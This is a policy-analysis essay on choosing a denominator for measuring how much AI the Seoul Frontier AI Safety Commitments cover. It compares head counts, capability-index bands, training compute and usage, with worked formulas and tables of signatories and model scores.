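# Choosing a denominator for measuring how much AI voluntary safety commitments cover

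## What a coverage figure is made of

Voluntary AI safety commitments are promises AI developers make, without a legal requirement, about how they will check their models for severe risks and when they will hold a model back. In May 2024, the UK and South Korean governments announced one such set, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at a summit in Seoul. Sixteen companies had agreed to it by then, and four have joined since. How much of the world's AI do the Seoul commitments cover?

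Twenty companies have signed, but that number is hard to interpret without a total to compare it with. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card on safety practices from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, grades nine leading developers. Seven of them have signed, or 78%. If the total included every start-up that trains a language model, the share would drop towards zero, even with no change to the commitments. A head count also gives Magic, a company working on coding models, the same weight as Google.

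The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the press release that named the first sixteen companies, makes a vaguer version of the claim when it says that they "represent the most significant AI technology companies around the world". This is a claim about coverage because it implies that companies outside the list matter less. But the release gives no measure of significance, so nobody can check it. ByteDance, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Tencent were not on the list then and are not on it now. How large a gap this leaves depends on whether significance means revenue, users, or the strength of a company's best model. The release also treats China as represented on the basis of one company, Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai).

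A usable coverage figure is the share of some total quantity of AI that belongs to developers who have signed voluntary safety commitments. This total, the denominator, could be the most capable models, the computation used to train models (training compute), the people who use them, the tokens they process (small units of text or other data), or use weighted by the harm it could do. Calculating a figure with any of these denominators first requires establishing what the signatories promised and which of them count as members.

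### What the signatories promised

The full text is in the database of AI governance documents AGORA, under *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Its eight numbered commitments centre on risk thresholds. Each company agrees to set out the level at which a severe risk from one of its models would be intolerable unless the company could adequately reduce it. It also agrees to explain how it chose that level and give specific examples of situations that would cross it. It agrees to assess its models before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training, and to monitor how close they are to the threshold.

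The company also has to describe in advance which safeguards will keep a model below its thresholds and what it will do if a model reaches one. If no mitigation can keep the risk below the threshold, the signatories commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". They promised to publish a safety framework showing how they would meet these commitments, focused on severe risks, by the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. The remaining commitments are about internal accountability, public transparency, and explaining how, if at all, outsiders take part in the process.

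Each company sets its own thresholds, though with input from "trusted actors" such as its home government, and may define them by a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which the model runs. Two signatories could therefore apply different thresholds to identical models and both keep their commitments. Companies may also change their approach as the science develops, as long as they publicly explain why. A coverage figure therefore measures how much AI is subject to a promise of this type, and it can be high even if the thresholds are lax.

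The UK government's official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), dates from 21 May 2024. Its list of signatories has changed once, on 7 February 2025, just before the French summit, when the government added the Chinese companies 01.AI and MiniMax and the American companies Magic and Nvidia. Some of the same developers have since made other pledges, including a White House commitment that six companies signed in September 2026 (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) names the Seoul commitments as part of its groundwork.

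### Developers or models

Companies signed the commitments, but the commitments apply only to some models. The text defines "frontier AI" as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". It also states that all references to models and systems "pertain to frontier AI models or systems only".

Read strictly, this class is very narrow. If a model has to match the most advanced models in existence, perhaps a handful qualify on a given day, and a model that qualified in May 2024 stopped qualifying when a clearly better one came out, even if its developer hadn't withdrawn from anything. A looser reading would admit models slightly behind the leaders, but the text doesn't define how far behind a model can be. It includes no benchmark score or training compute threshold, and the usefulness of compute thresholds is disputed.

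Some signatories may have no frontier model. Magic's published policy is forward-looking, committing the company to develop detailed tests for dangerous capabilities before it deploys frontier coding models. A signatory without a frontier model adds to a count of developers but not to a count of models the commitment currently covers. The two measures can also differ widely for a large signatory that runs one frontier model alongside a range of small, cheap models that handle most of its traffic.

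The numerator can include everything a signatory makes, on the theory that a company with a safety framework behaves differently in all its work. It can also be limited to the signatory's frontier models, which is what the commitments' text supports. I would not call the broader numerator a mistake, since a company may well apply its framework more widely than it promised to, but it measures the reach of the signatories and should not be reported as the reach of the commitments.

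### The formula

Take a list of *n* developers. Give each one a weight *w*, which is its quantity of whatever the denominator measures, and a membership score *s*, which is 1 if it has signed and 0 if it has not. Then

coverage = Σ(w·s) / Σw

The numerator is the sum of the signatories' weights, and the denominator is the sum of all developers' weights. If every developer has a weight of 1, the result is the share of developers that have signed, or mean(s). The British press release uses the phrase "most significant" in place of explicit weights *w*.

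A little algebra shows what the weights do. Divide the top and bottom by *n*, so that coverage becomes mean(w·s) / mean(w). The covariance of two quantities, a measure of how far they rise and fall together, is the mean of their product minus the product of their means:

Cov(w,s) = mean(w·s) − mean(w)·mean(s)

Moving the last term to the other side gives mean(w·s) = mean(w)·mean(s) + Cov(w,s). Dividing by mean(w) then leaves

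coverage = mean(s) + Cov(w,s) / mean(w)

The first term is the head count, which is the same for every denominator. The second is a correction for size. It is positive if signatories tend to be larger than other developers on the chosen measure, negative if they tend to be smaller, and zero if signing is unrelated to size. For a fixed list of developers, two denominators give different coverage figures only when this second term differs, for instance when the signatories have the most training compute but not the most users.

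Since *s* is always 0 or 1, the covariance has a form that is easier to picture. Write *p* for the share of developers that signed. Then

Cov(w,s) = p(1 − p) × (average weight of signatories − average weight of the others)

The choice of denominator affects coverage only through the gap in weight between the average signatory and the average outsider. How the signatories divide their weight among themselves does not matter, so two denominators can rank the companies quite differently and still give the same coverage. Agreement between two coverage figures is therefore weak evidence that the denominators are interchangeable.

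All of this is an identity, so it holds for any weights and gives no basis for choosing among them. It also assumes that each unit of weight belongs to exactly one developer. If Microsoft's cloud runs a DeepSeek model, the tokens could be assigned to Microsoft, which signed, or to DeepSeek, which did not. The Seoul text points towards the developer, because the signatories undertook to develop and deploy "their" frontier models responsibly. But an analyst who assigned the tokens to the host would get a different figure from the same data.

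### Four developers

Suppose the whole industry consists of four developers, A to D, and that A and B have signed. The numbers are invented.

| Developer | Signed | Training compute | Tokens | Of which from frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 50 | 20 | 10 |
| B | yes | 30 | 10 | 0 |
| C | no | 15 | 60 | 10 |
| D | no | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 2 of 4 | 100 | 100 | 20 |

By count, coverage is 50%. By training compute, it is 50 + 30 out of 100, or 80%. By tokens, it is 20 + 10 out of 100, or 30%. One could accurately describe the same two signatures as covering most of the industry or less than a third of it.

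The covariance formula should return the same results. The mean weight is 25 on both measures, because each column adds up to 100 across four developers, and mean(s) is 0.5. For compute, the mean of w·s is 80/4 = 20, so the covariance is 20 − 25 × 0.5 = 7.5. Dividing by 25 gives 0.3, and 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. For tokens, the mean of w·s is 30/4 = 7.5, the covariance is 7.5 − 12.5 = −5, and the correction is −0.2, which brings coverage down to 0.3. (The covariance here divides by *n*. Some spreadsheet functions divide by *n* − 1 instead, and with only four developers that would put compute coverage at 90%.)

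The measures differ because a typical signatory has 40 units of compute against 10 for a typical outsider, but only 15 units of tokens against 35. Developer C, which uses modest compute for training but serves a great many requests, accounts for nearly all of the token gap. If C signed, coverage would rise from 50% to 75% by count, from 80% to 95% by compute, and from 30% to 90% by tokens. A campaigner deciding whom to persuade next would therefore reach quite different conclusions depending on the measure used.

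Adding six tiny developers that haven't signed and have negligible compute and tokens lowers the head count from 50% to 20%. Compute coverage stays at 80%, and the correction for size grows from 30 points to 60 to make up the difference. The main reason to distrust head counts is that they depend on how many small companies the list includes, which barely affects a weighted figure.

In the last column, the choice between counting developers and counting models matters again. The signatories serve 30% of all tokens, but only half of A's tokens and none of B's come from a frontier model. If the numerator includes only the signatories' frontier models, as the Seoul text suggests, coverage is 10 out of 100, or 10%. An analyst might reasonably restrict the denominator to frontier models too, reasoning that the commitments were never meant to reach any others, and coverage would then be 10 out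 of 20, or 50%. A published figure for "coverage by tokens" could therefore be off by a factor of five if it doesn't specify which models are in the numerator and denominator.

### Signed, or signed and published

So far *s* has been 1 for any company that signed. The signatories also promised to publish a safety framework, which anyone can check, so a stricter test sets *s* to 1 only for companies that have both signed and published. Coverage on the signature test is called nominal coverage. Coverage on the publication test is the same or lower, and the difference is the share of total weight held by signatories that have not published. In the four-developer industry, if B had signed but not published a framework, coverage would drop from 80% to 50% by compute but only from 30% to 20% by tokens.

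Evidence from an earlier set of American pledges supports keeping the two tests apart. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored sixteen companies, all of which had signed those pledges. The six in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, each scored at least 66%. The other ten averaged 40.7%, and none scored above 60%. The shortfall was concentrated in these ten, and the covariance formula implies that a concentrated shortfall will change the coverage figure a lot with some denominators and hardly at all with others.

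METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has the most complete record for Seoul. The December 2025 edition of its running comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), counts twelve published frameworks. METR (2025) had listed the same twelve companies in March, so no company was added in the nine months after the deadline. The November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report* (*International AI Safety Report 2025*, 2025) likewise reported that "at least 12" companies had published or announced frameworks. METR's companion list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, accounts for the other eight signatories.

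| Status in METR's lists | Signed in May 2024 | Joined later |
|---|---|---|
| Framework published (12) | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| Something narrower published (2) | IBM, Samsung Electronics | |
| No framework published (6) | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | 01.AI, MiniMax |

IBM has summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung has published a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR counts neither among the twelve. Including one of them would raise the share of signatories that have published from 60% to 65%, and including both would raise it to 70%.

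The Future of Life Institute has more recent evidence, collected up to 3 June 2026, on two of the six. It found that Zhipu and Mistral had still not published about sixteen months after the deadline. MiniMax is not among the nine companies the institute grades, so METR's listing is the most recent information on it. The most recent full count is still twelve. Applying the stricter test to the institute's nine companies lowers the count from seven to five, or from 78% to 56%.

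*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) found that none of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework, and AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* likewise found that none had fulfilled the commitments. Missing frameworks are not only a Chinese problem, since five of the eight companies outside METR's twelve are not Chinese. But on METR's lists the publication test removes every Chinese company from the numerator, so the choice between the two tests will change the coverage figure most on denominators where Zhipu and MiniMax have a large share.

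Publication is still a low bar. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed twelve published frameworks and found many commitments too vague for an outsider to tell whether the company had kept them. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every point would score 54%, three times the median of about 18%. In METR's comparison, nine of the twelve frameworks contain capability thresholds and nine contain conditions for halting deployment, but only eight companies have both: Amazon, Anthropic, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI.

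One could count only those eight and report a third, stricter figure. However, the Seoul text lets companies define thresholds by things other than capability, so a framework without capability thresholds does not automatically break the promise. Each further refinement of the test would bring in more of the analyst's own judgment, while whether a framework exists is at least a yes-or-no question. The stricter figure would also be unstable. The Future of Life Institute also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause unilaterally when a model approaches a red line, and all four (counting Google DeepMind as Google) are among the eight.

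That answer is becoming less informative about voluntary commitments. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, and in May 2026 OpenAI (2026) released a new governance framework that it described as explaining how its practices align with Californian and European requirements. A signatory that publishes next year may be doing so to comply with the law rather than to keep the promise it made in Seoul. Some non-signatories also publish. Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed laboratory that is not on the Seoul list, released a risk management framework in 2025 with the consultancy Concordia AI. It scores 0 on both tests because it never signed, even though it has done more of what signatories promised than several of them have.

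## Counting the most capable models

A head count gives too much weight to small companies. One remedy is to ignore every model below some level of capability. An analyst picks a capability score, ranks the models by it, chooses a cutoff, and calculates what share of the models that meet it belong to signatories. In the coverage formula, those models have a weight of 1 and the rest have a weight of 0. Counting developers works the same way, with each company represented by its highest-scoring model.

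Of the five denominators, this one is closest to the Seoul text, which covers only frontier models. Coverage is easy to calculate, but it depends heavily on how capable a model must be to count. In late 2026, it could be anywhere from less than two-thirds to 100%.

### How a capability index works

A single test is a poor basis for ranking models, because the best ones soon get nearly everything right and their scores barely differ. Capability indices therefore combine many tests.

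Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, runs them on nine tests under standard conditions and takes a weighted average of the scores. Version 5 of its Intelligence Index gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and a general category that covers factual knowledge and reasoning. Raschka (2026) breaks down the result for Mistral Large 4, which scores 40.6, 18.9, 13.0 and 31.7 in the four categories. These average 26.05, and the official score is 26.

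The research organisation Epoch AI builds its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from 41 benchmarks. A model needs results on only four of them, so a plain average would reward developers whose models happened to take the easy ones. Epoch instead estimates how hard each benchmark is and fits a curve of roughly this form:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If *a* were 0.2, a value chosen for illustration, a model 10 points above that level should score 88% and one 20 points above it 98%. Scores that high are little help in telling which model is better. Epoch AI can tell which of two benchmarks is harder by comparing the results of models that took both, which lets it estimate every *C*,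 *D* and *a* together. Epoch then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Only differences between scores are meaningful, and they can shift slightly when new results are added.

Epoch's scale covers several years, so it is suitable for measuring how far one developer trails another. Artificial Analysis runs its own tests, so its scores depend less on what developers choose to report, but scores from different versions can't be compared. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download and run) grew from 3 points on version 4.3 to 12 points on version 5, the October 2026 revision. Tests with private questions or answers make up 60% of version 5's weight. Some of the increase may come from harder tests stretching the scale, and some probably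 comes from models that had done well on public questions because their developers had prepared them for those questions.

### The top of the ranking in late 2026

Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* ranks that model first, with a score of 65. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra is second, 5 points above GPT-6 Astra's 57. The table lists these scores with other version 5 scores from October and November.

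| Model | Developer | Score | Signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 65 | yes |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 62 | yes |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 60 | yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 59 | yes |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 57 | yes |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 50 | yes |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 46 | no |
| Muse Ember | Meta | 36 | yes |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | 32 | no |
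| GLM-5.3 | Zhipu AI | 32 | yes |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral AI | 26 | yes |

This is a selection, and it understates Meta, whose Muse Wonder Full leads one of the nine tests. But it is enough to calculate coverage for the most common cut-off, the top *k* models. In late October, Anthropic and OpenAI held the first five places and Google the sixth. Four newer models from the same companies have since scored 57 or more. Unless another company's model also entered above Kimi K3.1 Pro in those few weeks, three signatories hold at least the first ten places, and coverage is 100% for the top 1, 3, 5 or 10.

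A different index gives much the same result. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark of economically valuable work, but its developer, OpenAI, has also signed. In early September, a ranking by user preference in *AI大模型周榜* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, placed Moonshot's Kimi K3 highest among Chinese models, at 12th, with Zhipu's GLM-5.3 at 20th and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max at 22nd.

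The weakness of a top-*k* figure is that *k* is unrelated to what the models can do. Kimi K3.1 Pro would be outside the top ten whether it trailed the tenth model by one point or by thirty. A signatory can also push a non-signatory's model out of the count by releasing a slightly better one, even though the displaced model is no less capable than before.

### Widening the band

A time-based cut-off avoids this problem by including every developer whose best model at least matches the leader's score from a set number of months earlier. The table below applies four lags to scores Epoch AI published at the end of May 2026.

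| Lag | Leader at that time | Score to match | Developers that match it | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 months | GPT-5.5 Pro | 159.4 | OpenAI | 1 of 1 (100%) |
| 3 months | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.6 | OpenAI, Google | 2 of 2 (100%) |
| 6 months | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.5 | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta | 4 of 4 (100%) |
| 12 months | o3 | 147.3 | The same four, xAI, Zhipu, Moonshot, Alibaba | 6 of 8 (75%) |

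Coverage stays at 100% until the band is wide enough to include Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, at 151.6, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Max, at 150.2. DeepSeek-V3.2, at 146.5, just misses the 12-month line. MiniMax-M3 and DeepSeek's newer V4 Pro would probably clear it, because Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026) scored both at 44 that June, one point above Kimi K2.6. Adding DeepSeek, a non-signatory, and MiniMax, a signatory, would make coverage 7 of 10, or 70%.

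The stricter test, which counts only signatories with a published safety framework, does not change coverage in the three narrower bands. In the 12-month band, it excludes Zhipu, which lowers coverage from 75% to 63%.

By early December 2026, the three-month line was the level of GPT-6 Astra, which came out on 3 September. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all reached it, so coverage was still 100%. The 12-month line had moved up to Gemini 3 Pro. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released about three weeks after Gemini 3 Pro, had almost the same score. No single source ranks all the Chinese developers against that line, but several results allow a reasonable estimate. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found Zhipu's GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as GPT-5.2. In August, Willison noted that an updated DeepSeek V4 Pro had the same score as GLM-5.2 on Artificial Analysis' index, and that a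 small Alibaba model was one point behind. Moonshot's latest model is well ahead of Zhipu's on version 5 of the index.

Eight developers fall in the 12-month band. Five have signed (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Zhipu), and three have not (Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba). Coverage is 63%, and would be 67% if xAI also qualified. If only signatories with published frameworks count, coverage is 50%, or 56% with xAI.

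The six-month figure is the least certain. If only Meta joins the three leaders in that group, coverage is 100%. If Moonshot, which is outside the commitments, also qualifies, coverage is 80%. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro looks much closer to the leaders on version 4.3 of Artificial Analysis' index than on version 5, so the choice of version may determine whether Moonshot qualifies.

Coverage can rise again as the band widens, because some signatories' models are also far behind the most capable ones. Widening the band enough to include Mistral Large 4 would add a signatory and raise coverage. A high figure for a very wide band can therefore be misleading, since signatories with weak models offset non-signatories with strong ones.

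### A fixed level of capability

Cutoffs based on rank or lag are relative, so they move as the leading models improve. An absolute cutoff is a fixed level of capability, such as being able to give a novice substantial help with a biological weapon or to write working cyberattacks. Every model that reaches that level counts, however many better ones exist.

The general indices are poorly suited to drawing this line. None of Artificial Analysis' nine tests measures help with weapons. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* says that the general index contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so Epoch added 34 to build a separate cyber index. Tests of particular dangerous tasks are more informative. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists one from October 2026 in which GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working exploits for six releases, at roughly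 $1,000 each. An analyst could define the denominator as all models that can do this, but someone would then have to run the same test on every plausible model, including those whose developers would prefer not to find out whether they can.

Developers' own thresholds won't do as a substitute, because they differ from one company to the next.

### The moving frontier

Fixed and relative capability thresholds can give the same result at first and different results later. One possible fixed threshold is 150, GPT-5's score on Epoch's index. There is no evidence that danger begins at that score, but it was the best any company could offer in August 2025.

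Only OpenAI had reached 150 by the end of that month. Google had too by the end of November, and coverage was 100%. By the end of May 2026, Anthropic, Meta, Moonshot and Alibaba had also passed 150, and coverage was 4 of 6, or 67%. Coverage within three months of the leader was 100% on all three dates. The CAISI and Artificial Analysis results suggest that Zhipu and DeepSeek had also passed 150 by December, which would make coverage on the fixed line about 63%.

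A relative measure misses this change. Moonshot's models became more capable than the world's best model of the previous August, but the leaders also improved, so Moonshot stayed outside the band. If a model that capable was dangerous enough to need a safety framework in 2025, it presumably still needs one after better models appear. The number of outsiders with that capability can grow every year while coverage measured within a narrow band stays near 100%.

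A weakness of the fixed line is that the danger posed by a given level of capability can change. Defenders also get better models, and they can fix many of the software flaws that an older model can find. Biological defences may improve more slowly. A fixed line also becomes less selective over time. Once nearly every serious developer has crossed it, measuring coverage again amounts to counting developers.

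### Do new risks appear first at the top?

A defender of the narrow measure could reply that the commitments are meant for new dangers, which appear first in the most capable models. If the developers of those models have all signed, each new danger will first arise at a developer that has promised to assess it. Developers that haven't signed reach the same capability later, after governments and companies have had time to prepare. The strength of this argument depends on how much time they have.

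Epoch AI put the average lag of open-weight models on its general index at three months in October 2025 and four months, or 8 points, in May 2026. The lag in cyber capabilities is longer. In October 2026, Epoch estimated that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its cyber index, was 6 to 7 months behind. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reported a cyber lag of 4 to 7 months in July 2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI also found that the most capable models in its cyber evaluations had consistently been closed, which supports the claim about where new risks appear.

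Epoch notes some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them more aggressively to benchmarks, which would make these estimates of the lag too short. *How far behind are open models* supports this with data from 17 benchmarks, where the lag was 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones.

The definition of a lag can also shorten it. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) compares an open model with the first closed model that scored at least as high, which puts GLM-5.2 at 3.4 months behind. Applied to Epoch's scores, this method puts Kimi K2.6 five months behind, because Gemini 3 Pro had passed its score in November 2025. But Kimi K2.6 never matched Gemini 3 Pro. It had overtaken GPT-5, which was eight months old by then, so its real lag was between five and eight months. A model with a measured lag of five months can therefore fall outside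 a six-month band.

Open-weight developers and non-signatories are also different groups. In June 2026, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 scored highest among open-weight models on Artificial Analysis' index, and MiniMax-M3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro tied for second. Zhipu and MiniMax have both signed. Still, the models from Moonshot and Alibaba, the two non-signatories in Epoch's May table, were within 2 points of each other, though only one had open weights, so the open-weight lag is a fair guide to how far non-signatories trail.

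On this evidence, the reply is right about the order of events, but the head start lasts less than a year, and perhaps only four months. That is enough time to patch some software, but probably not to pass a law or stockpile a vaccine. The commitments also do not require anyone to use the time to prepare for less careful developers. If the model that catches up has open weights, its developer cannot recall copies already downloaded. The narrow figure is therefore a reasonable way to measure whether the companies likely to encounter a new danger first have promised to look for it. Measuring how much dangerous capability the commitments cover requires the 12-month band or a fixed line.

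### Gaps in the rankings

Public rankings omit models that companies keep to themselves. Anthropic did not release Claude Mythos 5 publicly, and *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that outside evaluators therefore could not test it. According to hugobowne, in *Epoch AI*, Anthropic runs an internal version of Epoch's index that relies mostly on its own benchmarks, so its scores are not comparable with the public ones. Since the known leaders have signed, adding their hidden models would probably leave coverage at the top unchanged. But it would raise the leading score, and outsiders would then be further behind the true frontier than the rankings suggest. (Harm that such models could do inside a company is a matter for risk weighting.)

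A public model's score depends on how long it is allowed to work on a problem. In October, a month before the 59 in the table, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 at its maximum effort setting and 35 at its lowest, which cost a tenth as much. At the lowest setting, it would rank below Kimi K3.1 Pro and slightly below Anthropic's small model, Claude Haiku 5.5, at maximum effort. Using each model's maximum score makes sense for measuring what a determined user could do with it, although most users will see weaker performance.

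A model's score also depends on its tools and safeguards. Artificial Analysis lets models run code on its hardest physics problems, which would presumably be much harder without that tool. When it tested Claude Fable 5, safeguards passed roughly 8% of the tasks to an older model, so the score combined the performance of two models. An analyst interested in dangerous capability would rather know how the stronger model performs alone, in case someone gets past the safeguards.

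Small errors in a model's score can move its company across the line. In Epoch's May table, Zhipu's GLM-5.1 scores 149.94, 0.06 points below GPT-5, with an uncertainty interval from 147.6 to 157.1. It is therefore unclear whether Zhipu had reached GPT-5's level, but counting it would raise coverage on the fixed line from 67% to 71%. With so few developers in the denominator, each one can change coverage by several percentage points. Artificial Analysis' tests are also mainly in English, which may put some Chinese models at a disadvantage.

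Counting models instead of developers adds a further distortion because it rewards companies that release many variants. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AI Model & API Providers Analysis* listed 644 models, including six entries for GPT-6 Astra at different effort settings. If a band contained those six entries and one Moonshot model, coverage would be 86% by entries and 50% by developers. Merging the effort settings only partly fixes this, because OpenAI had at least eleven distinct models above the 12-month line in May. Counting one model per developer removes the incentive to multiply variants, but it gives a company with a single strong model the same weight as Google.

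## Counting training compute

Compute is the usual way to give larger developers more weight. Each developer counts in proportion to the amount of arithmetic its chips do. EU and California laws already use training compute, measured in operations (FLOP). But people use "compute" for at least four quantities, and the Seoul signatories' share ranges from about 31% to 96% depending on which one the analyst picks.

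### Estimating a training run

For a model whose size and training data are public, a rule of thumb gives the answer:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model. Running the model on one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That comes to 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

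The rule assumes a dense model, which uses every parameter for every token. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count in the formula. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token. For 14.8 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a tenth of Llama's figure.

The other method starts from the hardware:

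training compute = chips × time × peak speed of each chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the chips reach. In an example from *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), one Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed would perform 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. Meta used 16,000 of the faster H100 chips for Llama 3.1 405B. At 40% utilisation, these chips would need about 70 days to perform 3.8 × 10^25 operations. The EU's guidelines include a version of this formula, and *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of language models, applies it to each stage of training. For reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from graded attempts, the developers also counted the 32 chips that ran the grader.

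Many developers publish neither the model's size nor the hardware used to train it, so Epoch AI estimates training compute from benchmark scores instead. On models whose compute it already knew, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It put Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B at 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, which wrongly placed the model above the EU's legal threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Because the estimates are based on benchmark scores, coverage figures that rely on them also partly reflect how capable the models are.

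### The legal lines

Training compute appealed to regulators for practical reasons. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that it correlates strongly with capability for a given type of model and is fairly easy to measure. A high threshold also exempts small developers, since the largest training runs cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. Heim and Koessler add that a developer can estimate training compute before training starts, and that a cloud provider can check it without seeing the model.

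Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Its provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump later revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP. California's legislature used the same threshold in Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, and in Senate Bill 53, which became law in 2025. SB 53 requires developers to publish a safety framework only if they also have more than $500 million in annual revenue.

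A fixed compute threshold covers more models every year. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) counted about 30 public models above 10^25 FLOP in April 2025 and two above 10^26. They forecast 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10^26. A threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run so far would cover a steadier number of new models, with a median of 14 to 16 a year. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, points out that the European Commission can amend its threshold on its own authority, while California's SB 53 requires only an annual reassessment.

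### Counting runs or adding them up

An analyst can count the models above a compute threshold or add up the FLOP used to train them. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of models above 10^25 FLOP allows both, though it gives numerical compute estimates for only 25 of its 33 entries. Three of the 33 models come from companies that have not signed the Seoul commitments: Aramco's Metabrain, ByteDance's Doubao-pro and Huawei's Pangu Ultra.

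| Measure | Total | Signatories | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models above 10^25 FLOP | 33 | 30 | 91% |
| The 25 with an estimate, counted | 25 | 22 | 88% |
| The same 25, FLOP added up | 1.24 × 10^27 | 1.20 × 10^27 | 96% |
| Models with an estimate above 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 2 | 100% |

Coverage of the 25 models is similar by count (88%) and by FLOP (96%), but the FLOP figure depends much more on a few models. xAI's Grok-3 accounts for 37% of the total FLOP, and Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 together account for 49%. If xAI had not signed, coverage would drop to 80% by count and 57% by FLOP.

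Training compute is usually concentrated in the largest models. Kumar and Manning found that each tenfold increase in model size comes with roughly ten times as much total compute, so models within a factor of ten of the largest account for about 90% of the total. Their data for 2023 fit this pattern. In some years, a single model accounts for much of the total, as GPT-3 did in 2020 with 46% of the compute they could trace. A sum of FLOP therefore mostly reflects who ran the few largest training jobs.

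Both figures depend on the list being complete. Epoch names 22 more models that might be above the line. If all of them came from non-signatories, coverage by count would be 30 of 55, or 55%. Adding up FLOP also requires a rule for models that share a base model. OpenAI probably built its reasoning model o1 on something like GPT-4o, so adding the full training compute of each could count the same run twice.

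DeepSeek is not on the list because DeepSeek-V3, the base for the company's R1 reasoning model, used about a third of the compute needed to reach the EU's line of 10^25 FLOP. DeepSeek's absence from the Seoul commitments is one of the main reasons to worry about their coverage, but it would not have affected a coverage figure based on that line.

### Four quantities called compute

A final training run is the one that produces the released model, and it is a small part of what a developer does. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which final runs took 9.6%. The rest went on experiments, on generating training data and on models that OpenAI never released. From stock market filings, they put the share at 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Zhipu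 AI. (These are shares of spending. Chips in experiments stand idle more often, so the shares of FLOP are probably higher.)

The choice between the two quantities changes each company's relative weight. OpenAI outspent MiniMax by about 35 to 1 on research and development compute, but by only about 15 to 1 on final training runs.

Developers also use chips for inference, which means answering users' requests. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025. Companies also often don't own the chips they use. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, rent nearly all their compute from cloud providers.

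| Quantity | The question it answers |
|---|---|
| Final training runs | Who trained the models that cross a given line? |
| All research and training | Who can discover new capabilities, including in models they never release? |
| All compute a developer uses | How much of the world's AI work do signatories run? |
| Chips owned | Who could supply computing power or withhold it? |

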